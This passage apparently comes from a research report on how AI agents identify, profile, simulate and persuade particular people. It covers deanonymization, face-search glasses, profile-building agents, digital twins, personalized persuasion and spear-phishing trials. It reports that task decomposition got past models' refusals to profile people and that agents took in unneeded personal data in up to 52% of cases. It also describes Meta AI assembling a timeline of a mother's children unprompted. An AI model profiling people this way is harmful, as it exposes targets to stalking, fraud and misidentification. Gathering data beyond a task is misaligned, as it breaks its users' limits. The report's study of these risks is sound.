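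If only 100 of 1,000 pseudonymous accounts can be identified from anything on the web, and the agent names 67% of those correctly, it gives 67 right answers. In the Hacker News test, it named the wrong person for 25 of 338 accounts, or 7.4%. At that rate, it would also give 74 wrong answers across the 1,000 accounts. Of the 141 people it named, 48% would be right, compared with 90% in the Hacker News test. The sole reason for the drop is that a smaller share of the accounts can be identified.

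If a share π of the accounts can be identified, precision is 0.67π / (0.67π + 0.074). That is 82% when half of the accounts are identifiable and 8% when one in a hundred is. When fewer than about 11% are identifiable, most of the names are wrong.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the 7.4% stays the same. All 25 errors in the test involved people the agent could in principle have found. When there is nobody to find, the agent might give up more often, but it might also settle on a lookalike more often because there is no better match.

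An attacker who can adjust the threshold can reduce false matches by naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues examined this with the split Reddit accounts, adding 5,000 users who had no match in the pool. They calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still reach 90% precision, but it would name only about 9% of the accounts that had one.

That result is less certain than it sounds. Among a million such accounts, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To reach 90% precision, it could name only one wrong person in the million. A test with 5,000 unmatched users can't measure an error rate that low. At that threshold the test would have to show no errors, which could easily happen by luck even if the true rate were one in 5,000. At that rate, the million accounts would produce 200 wrong names along with the nine right ones.

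An attacker also has to know where to set the threshold. The researchers could find the setting that gave 99% precision because they had the correct answers. Someone targeting real accounts would have to build a similar set of known answers or guess the setting.

### The people wrongly named

Each of the 74 wrong answers in the example is a real person's name attached to posts that person didn't write.

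The agent looks for someone who fits the description, so the engineer it wrongly names probably has the right job in the right city, perhaps even at the right company. That makes the mistake convincing and hard to rebut. The account's real owner would also say "It isn't my account," and although the real owner could settle the matter, they have every reason to stay quiet. The man Newsweek named as Bitcoin's creator has had this problem, even though he could deny the claim to many reporters.

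Being careful online doesn't prevent misidentification either. A pseudonymous writer can at least leave out their employer's name. Someone who has never had a pseudonymous account can't reduce the risk of resembling a person who has one, or delete that person's posts. Having more information online may even make them more likely to be picked, because the agent can only name people it can find.

People who ask for an identification often have little reason to check it. An employer who rejects an applicant over posts she never wrote loses one candidate among many, and the applicant may never learn why she was rejected. A government looking for a critic may not mind frightening the wrong person. A harassment campaign can do its damage before anybody looks at the evidence. An investigator who spends ten hours on an account will usually find facts that count against a match as well as for it,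 whereas someone who paid $2 may have only a name and a plausible explanation.

The low price exposes people who depend on anonymity, including the activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers that Lermen and colleagues list. It also makes it practical to run searches that no investigator would have taken on because the chance of success was too low, and in those searches the wrong names outnumber the right ones.

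Lermen and colleagues recommend that websites limit automated downloads of their users' posts. This should hinder someone who wants to unmask a whole forum, but it does much less to protect one person from a determined enemy, who can open the account's page and copy the posts.

### Searching by face

Most people can't hide their face in public the way they can leave their employer out of their posts. Face recognition software also works by matching. It turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with those stored for other faces. A face search engine does this with photos collected from the web and returns links to the pages where similar faces appear.

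The Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio used one of these engines in I-XRAY, their 2024 camera-glasses project. According to Belanger's *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*, the company behind the engine said it doesn't identify people and only points to photos. But the pages it points to often contain the person's name. I-XRAY used a language model to extract the name and other details from the results, and the students credited the combination of search engine and language model with making the whole search automatic.

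They tried it on Kashif Hoda, among others, while he was waiting for a train near Harvard Square. *Two Students Created Face Recognition Glasses. It Wasn't Hard* (Hill, 2024) reports that Nguyen asked Hoda for directions, then came back a few minutes later, asked whether he was the person who did a certain kind of work, and said he had read some of it. They shook hands. *Dox Glasses* (Tatter, Vaitkus and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hoda found out what had happened a month later, when a video of the project went viral.

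Nguyen had presented the match to Hoda as a question. If the software had been wrong, Hoda would have said no, and the mistake would have caused an awkward moment. Someone who matches a name to an anonymous account can't check the match as easily.

There are no figures for I-XRAY comparable to those for anonymous accounts. The students said they had identified dozens of people, but some of the results are in dispute, and the news reports don't give the number of attempts. Belanger mentions one clear failure, in which the system couldn't identify Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, because he had opted out of the face search engine.

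The students urged everyone to do the same. Opting out works for someone who knows the engine exists and opts out before anyone searches for them. They have to repeat it for each engine, and where no law restricts the database, there may not be much else they can do.

Meta, which makes the glasses, replied that the same risks exist with ordinary photos of people. The software does work the same way on any photo, but the glasses make the photo easier to get, because most people notice a stranger pointing a phone at their face. The wearer is also within a few meters of the target and so knows where the person is now, which a face search on an old photo may not reveal.

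### Camera glasses in late 2026

Meta and Google had declined to release what the students built, but Meta has since come closer to doing so. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add a feature known internally as "Name Tag" to its smart glasses, which would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant (MacRumors, *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, 2026). An internal document proposed launching it "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy with other things (Roth, *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses*, 2026).

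In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that much of the system was already in the glasses' companion app, installed on more than 50 million phones, though the code was switched off. According to virtual.reality.news, an outside researcher got it to work by adding a face to the app's database by hand, and the app produced a "Person recognized" alert when the same face appeared again.

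Accounts of the feature's purpose differ. Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* describes it as recognizing faces that the glasses had captured before. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that examined the code itself, says it could identify strangers in public. Whether the glasses can do that depends on whose faces are in the database. If it holds only people the wearer has added, the glasses can name a colleague but not a stranger on a train. Meta could make them able to name a large share of the people on that train by filling the database with its users' profile pictures, with almost no change to the matching software.

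Meta removed the facial recognition code the day after WIRED's story. Meta's communications chief called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). EFF notes that the company wouldn't tell WIRED whether it plans to bring the system back.

Smart glasses with cameras have become common. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) puts their sales in the millions each year, and some schools, courts and restaurants have begun to ban them.

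Google has taken a different approach with the glasses it will start selling on December 10, 2026. They hide other people's faces whenever the wearer uses Gemini, Google's AI model, according to *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public* (Stinson, 2026). This should stop a wearer from asking Gemini who someone is, but it may not stop one who takes an ordinary photo and gives it to a face search engine. The students who built I-XRAY added the face search themselves, so they didn't need the manufacturer's cooperation.

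The new glasses also have a light that shows when they are recording, and the camera stops working if the wearer covers the light. Ardayfio said he and Nguyen had covered the light on theirs, which this design should prevent. But the light was on when Nguyen approached Hoda, and Hoda didn't realize what it meant.

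## Assembling scattered public facts into a profile

A requester who already has the target's name may want to know everything else, such as where she works, who her friends are and when she leaves the house. Combining facts that are each public, accurate and unremarkable can reveal much of this.

### How dull facts add up

*Profiling for Pennies* gives the example of someone whose LinkedIn page names an employer and whose sports app shows visits to a gym. Neither fact alone would help a stranger much, but together they suggest which way the person travels and at about what time, which is enough for someone to lie in wait.

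Combination also matters because many ways of hurting someone require several facts at once. A burglar, for example, needs both an address and a time when nobody is home. Suppose a fraud requires four facts about the target, and a searcher has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. The searcher would find all four less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). If the chance of finding each fact rose to 90%, the searcher would find all four 66% of the time, or about eighty times as often. The actual increase would be smaller because one page often holds several facts, so the chances are not independent.

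This makes it hard to protect people by screening facts one at a time. A filter for sensitive information would let through both the employer's name and the gym visits, because each seems harmless on its own.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps describe what goes wrong. It defines any flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender shares the information. A flow respects privacy when all five fit the norms of the setting. Changing one can violate those norms even if the information stays the same.

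In response to a video from Kalie Robins, a Utah mother, Meta AI suggested questions about her child, including how old her daughters were. Harrison Dupré reported that Meta AI answered that question with a timeline based on birthday posts and birth announcements, including a post by the girls' grandmother that showed one of them as a newborn.

| Parameter | The grandmother's post | Meta AI's answer |
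|---|---|---|
| Subject | Her granddaughter | The same girl |
| Sender | The grandmother | Meta AI |
| Recipient | Mostly family and friends | Someone watching the mother's video |
| Type of information | News of a birth | An entry in a timeline of two children's ages |
| Transmission principle | Sharing family news | Answering a question about a child |

Only the subject stayed the same. If the grandmother's post was public, any stranger could have read it before, but few would have looked for it.

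The theory works best when people agree on the norms, and for public posts they often don't. *Profiling for Pennies* surveyed 60 people, recruited through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, about six situations such as dating and online gaming. Respondents rated a stranger combining information from several sources as more invasive than a stranger inferring something from one. But their answers on whether systematically profiling someone from public data invades that person's privacy ranged from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion".

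The paper treats this split as support for Nissenbaum because it shows that the labels "public" and "private" don't settle the matter. That reading seems generous, because if a violation is a breach of shared norms, people have to share some norms, and these 60 apparently didn't. The theory can show exactly what changed between the grandmother's post and Meta AI's answer, but people can still disagree about whether the change was wrong.

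### From a name and an employer

*Profiling for Pennies* sorts what a stranger can learn about someone into three tiers.

- **Stated** information is there to read, such as an email address on a homepage.
- **Inferred** information follows from a single source that doesn't state it. The paper borrows the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on her commute and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The first detail suggests Melbourne and the second suggests her age.
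- **Aggregated** information appears in no single source and comes from combining several.

One volunteer's hobby account had location-tagged posts from cafés near work in one city, weekend posts from a second city, and regular reviews of expensive restaurants in both. From these, the researchers' software worked out a weekly trip, the location of the family home and a rough income bracket. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked, because no single post had seemed sensitive.

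IcebergExplorer is a software agent that starts with a person's name and affiliation. It searches the web in up to five rounds, discards pages that seem to be about someone else, and keeps a running record of what it finds. After each round, a language model checks the record for gaps and for conclusions that several sources together support.

The researchers first tested the agent on 30 consenting people, each the first author on a paper at a recent computer science conference. The table compares the agent, running on three different models, with an ordinary chatbot and with people doing the same task.

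| Method | Facts per person | Share correct | Time | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 min | 0% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 min | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 min | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 min | 3% |
| Human analysts | 15 | 100% | 18 min | – |

The paper's headline result of over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3 combines figures from different versions of the system. The $3 figure is for Gemini, which took 21 minutes. The only version that met both the accuracy and time limits in this test used GPT-4o, which refused to profile nine of the 30 people. Still, all the versions were cheap and quick enough for almost anyone to use.

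The comparison with people also needs care. The paper's "human experts" were three doctoral students in computer science, not professional investigators. A person compiling a profile has little reason to list every prize and conference paper separately, while the software counts each as a fact. The students made no mistakes, whereas the Gemini version got about seven facts wrong per person and the GPT-4.1 version about 21. The agent did better with photos. With Gemini, 83% of those it found were genuine and showed the right person, compared with 40% for the students.

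GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time on skills and career history, and 21% of the time on personality, values and beliefs. Gemini scored 98% on that last category, although it is hard to see how annotators working from public pages could verify someone's values.

Much of what the agent found would fit on a CV. The largest categories were accomplishments and online profiles, and the people surveyed rated accomplishments at only 3.1 out of 7 for sensitivity. They rated health and finances at 7.0, but the agent found almost nothing about either, so the number of facts overstates the harm. Location is the worrying exception, because people rated it at 6.9 and the agent's reports about it were right about 87% of the time, averaged across the models.

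### Why academics are easy to profile

Researchers are unusually easy targets. Their careers depend on publishing under their own names, and universities, journals and conferences keep permanent pages about them. A researcher's name and affiliation usually identify one person, whereas dozens of people with the same common name might work for a large retailer. The paper uses researchers as a deliberate worst case, partly because academic records made the facts easier to check.

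It then tested the agent, running on GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent never refused and found 68 facts per person in about six minutes, a third fewer than it had found about the researchers with the same model. The volunteers checked their own profiles and judged 92% of the facts correct. The figure for the researchers was 79%, perhaps because annotators had checked those profiles against public sources, while the volunteers knew their own lives.

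Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said they had no control over the sources. The team helped several volunteers use their profiles to send erasure requests that cited specific pages, and the publishers removed the material. People can use the software to audit their own exposure, but it works the same way on anyone else's name.

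### Who refused, and when

Whether a model refused to profile someone depended heavily on how it received the request. Without web access, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70%, GPT-4o refused 10%, and DeepSeek V3 refused none. These refusals protected hardly anyone, because even the most accurate model got only 7% of its facts about the researchers right.

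The chatbots tested had declined requests when they had little to reveal, but once web search was turned on and they could look the person up, they refused none.

The contrast was sharpest for Gemini, which refused all 30 requests as a "deep research" product that searches the web at length and writes a report, but only one inside IcebergExplorer. This is probably because IcebergExplorer divides the work into small clerical tasks, such as rating a search result or updating a record, and no single task looks much like profiling.

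The researchers tried instructing the models not to help profile private individuals. This blocked nothing at almost every stage, and its best result was stopping 7% of GPT-4o's attempts at one stage. They also tested a defense that targets could use themselves, placing text on a personal page to distract the model or feed it false facts. This worked in at most 0.23% of cases.

### From a pseudonymous account

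*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system that starts with a pseudonymous account rather than a name. Four specialized agents collect the account's public activity and extract personal attributes from it. Du and colleagues tested the system on two real-world datasets and one synthetic one, and found it effective and efficient. They also found that the attributes it inferred were sensitive and useful for identifying the person.

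IcebergExplorer starts with a known person and searches many websites for information about them, so it depends heavily on what employers, universities and relatives have published. AutoProfiler uses what the account's owner has written, which gives the owner more control, at least over future posts. Old posts are harder to control because few people remember everything they have mentioned over several years.

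A profile can be used to harm someone even if it doesn't include their name, because the requester can reach them through their account. A scammer who learns that an anonymous poster is recently divorced and short of money can send them a private message without knowing who they are. A stalker is more likely to use the profile to find a name. Lermen and colleagues' system for finding names also began by summarizing what an account's posts revealed.

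### When nobody asked for a profile

In all these tests, someone set out to profile a person or an account. Robins had no plan to profile her daughters, but Meta AI suggested the questions and she clicked them to see what would happen.

According to Tech Times UK, Robins said that besides the girls' names and ages, it showed her a photo she believed she had deleted years earlier, and that some of the information could have led a stranger to their school. Nobody has explained where the photo came from, though it could have been a relative's copy.

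According to Marketplace, Meta fixed the issue behind the suggested questions. It is unclear from that account whether Meta AI would still assemble the same answer for a viewer who typed the question.

The suggestions still matter because they remove the last bit of effort, thinking of the question. A bored viewer who would never have searched for a child's name might click the question when it appears under the video. *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children from Social Media*, an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, classes the case as harm that has already occurred, citing distress and a violation of privacy. An AI system wrote the entry, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

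Meta's newer assistant, Muse, compiles information before anyone asks a question. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that its internal instructions have it map users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that Muse is instructed to update pages hourly about a user's friends, family and colleagues, covering their personal history and ways to strengthen the relationship. The people described never agreed to this. Most users would want such a page for a harmless reason, such as remembering a friend's birthday, but a controlling partner or jealous colleague would also have the profile without having to compile it.

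#### Names that turn up during other work

An agent can also identify someone while doing unrelated work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces InferLink, a benchmark that measures how often this happens. Each case pairs an anonymized source with a second source that has overlapping clues, and exactly one person connects them. Some instructions ask the agent to identify the person, while others ask only for an ordinary analysis.

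Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases even when the task was an ordinary analysis. GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when the instructions asked for an identification. A system prompt about privacy could suppress these identifications, but the agents then did worse at the assigned task.

Twenty cases is a small sample, so the result is consistent with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The researchers also made sure that every case contained a match. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent makes a connection when the evidence is available, and provides little information about how often a company's files contain such evidence. Still, an analyst who asks for a summary of anonymous survey responses doesn't expect a respondent's name, and may not know what to do with it.

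Ko and colleagues also tested deliberate identification using search histories that AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They selected 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate. The rate would be much lower for histories chosen at random. But identifying the person behind a history can turn hundreds of anonymous searches into a profile of that person, including searches about illness, debt and family crises.

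#### Taking more than the task needs

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier step, when an agent decides which records to open. Its 1,182 cases use synthetic records and harmless instructions. In one, a medical assistant needs two blood-test results and can request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a national ID number and a home address.

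All ten agents tested took in personal data that the task didn't require, in anywhere from 6.8% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally took more unnecessary data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. GPT-5.1 was an exception. It completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but took unnecessary data in only 21% of cases.

The standard is strict. Data counts as necessary only if the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it, so opening a second file to double-check an answer counts as overreach, even though a conscientious human assistant might do the same. The 52% therefore somewhat overstates the problem, but fetching a home address along with a blood-sugar reading is harder to excuse.

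A prompt about the kinds of data to avoid reduced overreach, but more than half of it remained for each of the five agents that received the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overreach rate fell from 48% to 36%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 21% to 12%. Limiting which fields the agent can request should work better, because it doesn't rely on the agent following instructions.

Taking in unneeded data doesn't by itself make a profile, and these tests used internal records, not the open web. Under this report's definition, the capability becomes person-directed only when someone wants the information because of whom it concerns. That person can then get it easily. After each task, the researchers asked the agents about the sensitive information, and the agents revealed it in 17% to 58% of cases. They revealed it most often in cases built around inference, such as working out from someone's itemized purchases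 that she is pregnant.

### The objection that it was already public

Meta's defense is that its answers use only what the viewer can already access. This is a version of a common objection, that each fact was already public and the software only does what a patient person could have done. The objection has some merit, because restricting the combination of public facts could also restrict biography, background checks, much journalism, and even the audits that showed the volunteers what strangers could find out about them.

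The results in *Profiling for Pennies* partly support the objection. Three students needed only 18 minutes per researcher to find 15 correct facts. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that is about $9 of work, compared with less than $3 for the agent. Saving about $6 makes no difference to someone who badly wants information about a particular researcher.

The objection is strongest when the target published the facts herself, meant strangers to read them, and put them in one place. A chatbot that summarizes a scientist's homepage, for example, does roughly what she hoped a reader would do. The objection also has some force when another company has already combined the facts, as with the data-broker listings that Grok cited for home addresses.

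The reply is that the effort of finding and combining the facts protected people. Ko and colleagues argue that removing names from records used to work reasonably well because identifying people took expertise and labor, even though it was always possible. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about rap sheets.

On this view, the $6 saving matters because of the people who would never have spent 18 minutes searching. An annoyed commenter or a mildly curious neighbor can now get a profile by typing a name. Each correct fact also cost less, at just over 3 cents for the agent with Gemini compared with about 59 cents for the students at the same assumed wage.

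The reply is strongest when the conclusion didn't exist anywhere until the software produced it. The volunteer with the café posts had published meals and locations, but never a weekly schedule or an income bracket. The reply is also strong when other people published the facts. Telling someone they should have been more careful makes little sense when the information came from a university newsletter, and none when the target is a child whose grandmother announced her birth.

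The reply has a weakness too, because the protection never covered everyone equally, and search engines had been weakening it for decades. Someone can accept that people have lost something valuable and still deny that they had a right to it.

People relied on the difficulty of assembling scattered facts when they decided what to post. Robins accepted that she had chosen to put her children online, but wrote that she hadn't known she was "handing AI pieces it could assemble". Her relatives can be more careful with future pictures, but deleting the old ones may not be enough, because archives and other people's copies can outlast the originals.

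## Predicting and persuading one particular person

Modeling a person means using known facts about them to predict unstated traits, answers and reactions, such as the target's age, her opinion of her boss, or whether she would answer a message from an old classmate. A requester may want these predictions because a profile contains only published facts.

Predicting how a group will answer is a different task from predicting how one person will. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that uses no interviews or individual training records. On survey questions it had not seen in training, only about 4.5% of its simulated respondents would have to switch answers to match the real distribution. That accuracy is useful to a pollster, but it can't show how any particular voter answered.

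Knowledge about a group can look like knowledge about an individual. If 70% of a country's nurses favor a policy, someone who guesses that a particular nurse favors it has a 70% chance of being right without knowing anything else about her. A model of one person is only worth having if it predicts more accurately than that kind of guess.

### Inferring traits from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It scored highest on sex (97.8%) and lowest on income (62.5%). The researchers also ran the comments through commercial software that deletes place names and other identifying details. GPT-4 was still 55% accurate on location, down from 86%, when given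 the edited comments, which still contained local slang and references to local habits.

The Reddit users never confirmed any of these answers. The researchers read the profiles and wrote the answer key themselves, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers, who could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from. It covers only the 1,066 attributes those readers felt fairly sure about, or about two of a possible eight per user. The test doesn't show how well GPT-4 would guess the rest, and someone who asks for a particular woman's income may get an answer whether or not her posts support one.

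The same team simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation toward personal details. It worked out the other party's location, age or sex 59% of the time. GPT-4 played both sides, so real people might give away more or less. In this setup, the target takes part in the conversation without knowing its purpose.

Newer systems handle more of the steps around the inference. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extract stated details, such as names and phone numbers, from profiles better than keyword search and other older methods. AutoProfiler, from Du and colleagues, also gathers the posts itself.

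### Simulating an individual

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to predict individuals' answers to almost any question. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

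The best-known result is that the simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers, a ratio of 0.85. Dividing by the participants' consistency makes sense because people change their minds and click carelessly, and no model could predict all of that. But it raises every method's score, even that of a method that knows nothing about the person.

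A revised version from November 2026, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, lets readers see how much this matters. Predicting that everyone would give the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3% of the time.

| Method | Answers matched | Divided by self-consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
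| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column measures accuracy from the baseline of always guessing the most common answer, instead of from zero. On that scale, a two-hour interview gets the model halfway to predicting someone as well as they predict themselves. That is impressive, but it gives a very different impression from "87% as accurate", which is the same result measured from zero.

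Few people will agree to be interviewed by someone who is targeting them. A full interview may not be necessary, though. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text was about 1,300 words per person, and many people have posted far more than that online. However, posts are a poorer source because they may be mostly about one subject, such as cycling, whereas an interviewer asks about family, work and politics.

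### Digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results. In this literature, a digital twin is a language model given rich information about a real person so that it can answer as they would. The team built its twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 studies in which the people and their twins answered the same new questions, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

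The accuracy score is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins built from only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. By this measure, adding hundreds of answers about someone's personality, abilities and preferences to demographic facts such as age, sex and political party did not detectably improve accuracy.

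The full twins had a higher average correlation than the demographic ones, 0.20 compared with 0.145. But 0.20 is still low. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, twins that accurate would put two people in the right order on a question about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The two teams' correlations measure different things. In 2024 Park and colleagues compared each person with their simulation across many questions. A model can score well on that measure by predicting popular answers, even if it doesn't capture how one person differs from the next. Peng and colleagues compared many people on one question at a time, which removes this advantage. The first method can be misleading, as a personality test in Park and colleagues' revision shows. Simulations given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 with participants' traits, but their average error was the same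 as if they had predicted the sample average for everyone.

The revision addresses part of Peng and colleagues' criticism. Simulations built from demographics agreed with a generic simulation more often (75%) than with the real person (61%). Those built from interviews and surveys combined agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). So a current model with enough first-hand material picks up something specific to the person.

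The interview simulations captured much less about behavior. The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.28 on average, the same error as guessing the group's average choice for everyone. When participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Adding survey answers didn't help. A scammer wants to know what a target will do when money is involved, and a two-hour interview gave the model no measurable advantage over the group average in predicting that.

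### Whether personal facts make an argument stronger

A persuader may not need to predict exactly what someone will do if knowing a few facts about them helps in choosing the right argument. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them.

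*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), among others, cites that figure as the gain from personalization. But the comparison both replaces the human with a machine and gives the machine the personal facts. The effect of personalization is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a calculation error and withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with P = 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. With only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, the experiment was too small to show whether the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

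*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked about political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale. In the simplest form of personalization, the model received the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. Other versions also used nine demographic and political facts about the person to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. Overall, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

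For comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.3. Personal information therefore added about a twentieth of the 8.3-point effect.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues reported odds on a five-point scale, where a large percentage increase can reflect a modest change of opinion, and their participants argued for a randomly assigned side they may not have believed in. Hackenburg and colleagues reported the average change in people's own opinions. The smaller study could not have detected a gain of 0.43 points, and its corrected interval does not rule one out.

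The larger study may understate how much knowing someone helps to persuade them, because even its "non-personalized" models read the person's replies in conversations that averaged seven turns. They could adapt to the person's objections without any prior information about the person. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, and some of that gain may come from this adaptation.

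Other experiments have had mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for GPT-4's tailored messages over its generic ones, even when the model had more personal attributes to work from. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that the result covered only one model and one way of prompting it, and that they expected later work to find some effect. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

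Results also depend on whether researchers measure feelings, opinions or actions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what they gave to charity. Effects may shrink outside the laboratory too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of hidden persuasion hardly changed people's political views.

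### Phishing emails written for one reader

Phishing is sending a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors that message to the recipient. Researchers who run spear phishing trials can measure what people do by counting clicks.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile, and composed an email using the person's projects, interests and collaborators (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Among 101 people divided into four groups, the click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for the automated emails, and 56% for emails the AI wrote with human help. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen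 and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rates.

The control email's 12% click rate is a weak baseline. The researchers made that email by toning down real spam until email providers stopped blocking it, so it probably differed from the others in quality as well as in personal detail. The experts sent everyone in their group essentially the same email, an invitation to a research project with the recipient's name on it, and it did as well as the emails built from individual profiles. The trial therefore shows that AI can write a convincing email to a student or researcher, but provides no evidence that the detailed profiles helped. The groups had about 25 people each, so the true rate behind a 54% result could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which would make them more likely to click.

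In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training.

| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (written by people), 3.7% (written by AI) |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
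| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |

BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from one of the institutes involved, says that AI tailoring multiplied clicks by 2.4, while the paper says 2.74. The difference seems to come from using different generic emails as the baseline. Both ratios are probably too high, because only people with information online could receive tailored emails, while most of the generic ones went to people with none, who may differ in other ways or may no longer use the account. Among the 600 people with an online presence who were sent generic emails, about 5.9% clicked, averaging across the subgroups. The click rate for tailored emails was slightly less than double that. Some of the remaining gain may come from a better pretext, since many of the tailored emails offered things like conference invitations, while one of the generic ones was a familiar password scam.

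Tailored emails got fewer clicks when the AI had more information about the recipient. Of the people with the shortest profiles, 12.7% clicked, compared with only 6.3% of those with the longest, barely above the 5.3% and 5.6% that generic emails got from that group. Czybik and colleagues found that with a long profile the AI paraphrased more and drifted off the subject, so its emails included fewer concrete details.

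The human writer had the same information as the AI and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each target. The human's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. The AI's main advantage was its price, about 3 cents an email, which matters to a criminal with thousands of targets but hardly at all to someone with one. However, the researchers used small models that run on local hardware, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in an informal trial, so current models would probably narrow the gap. The staff also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have lowered all the success rates.

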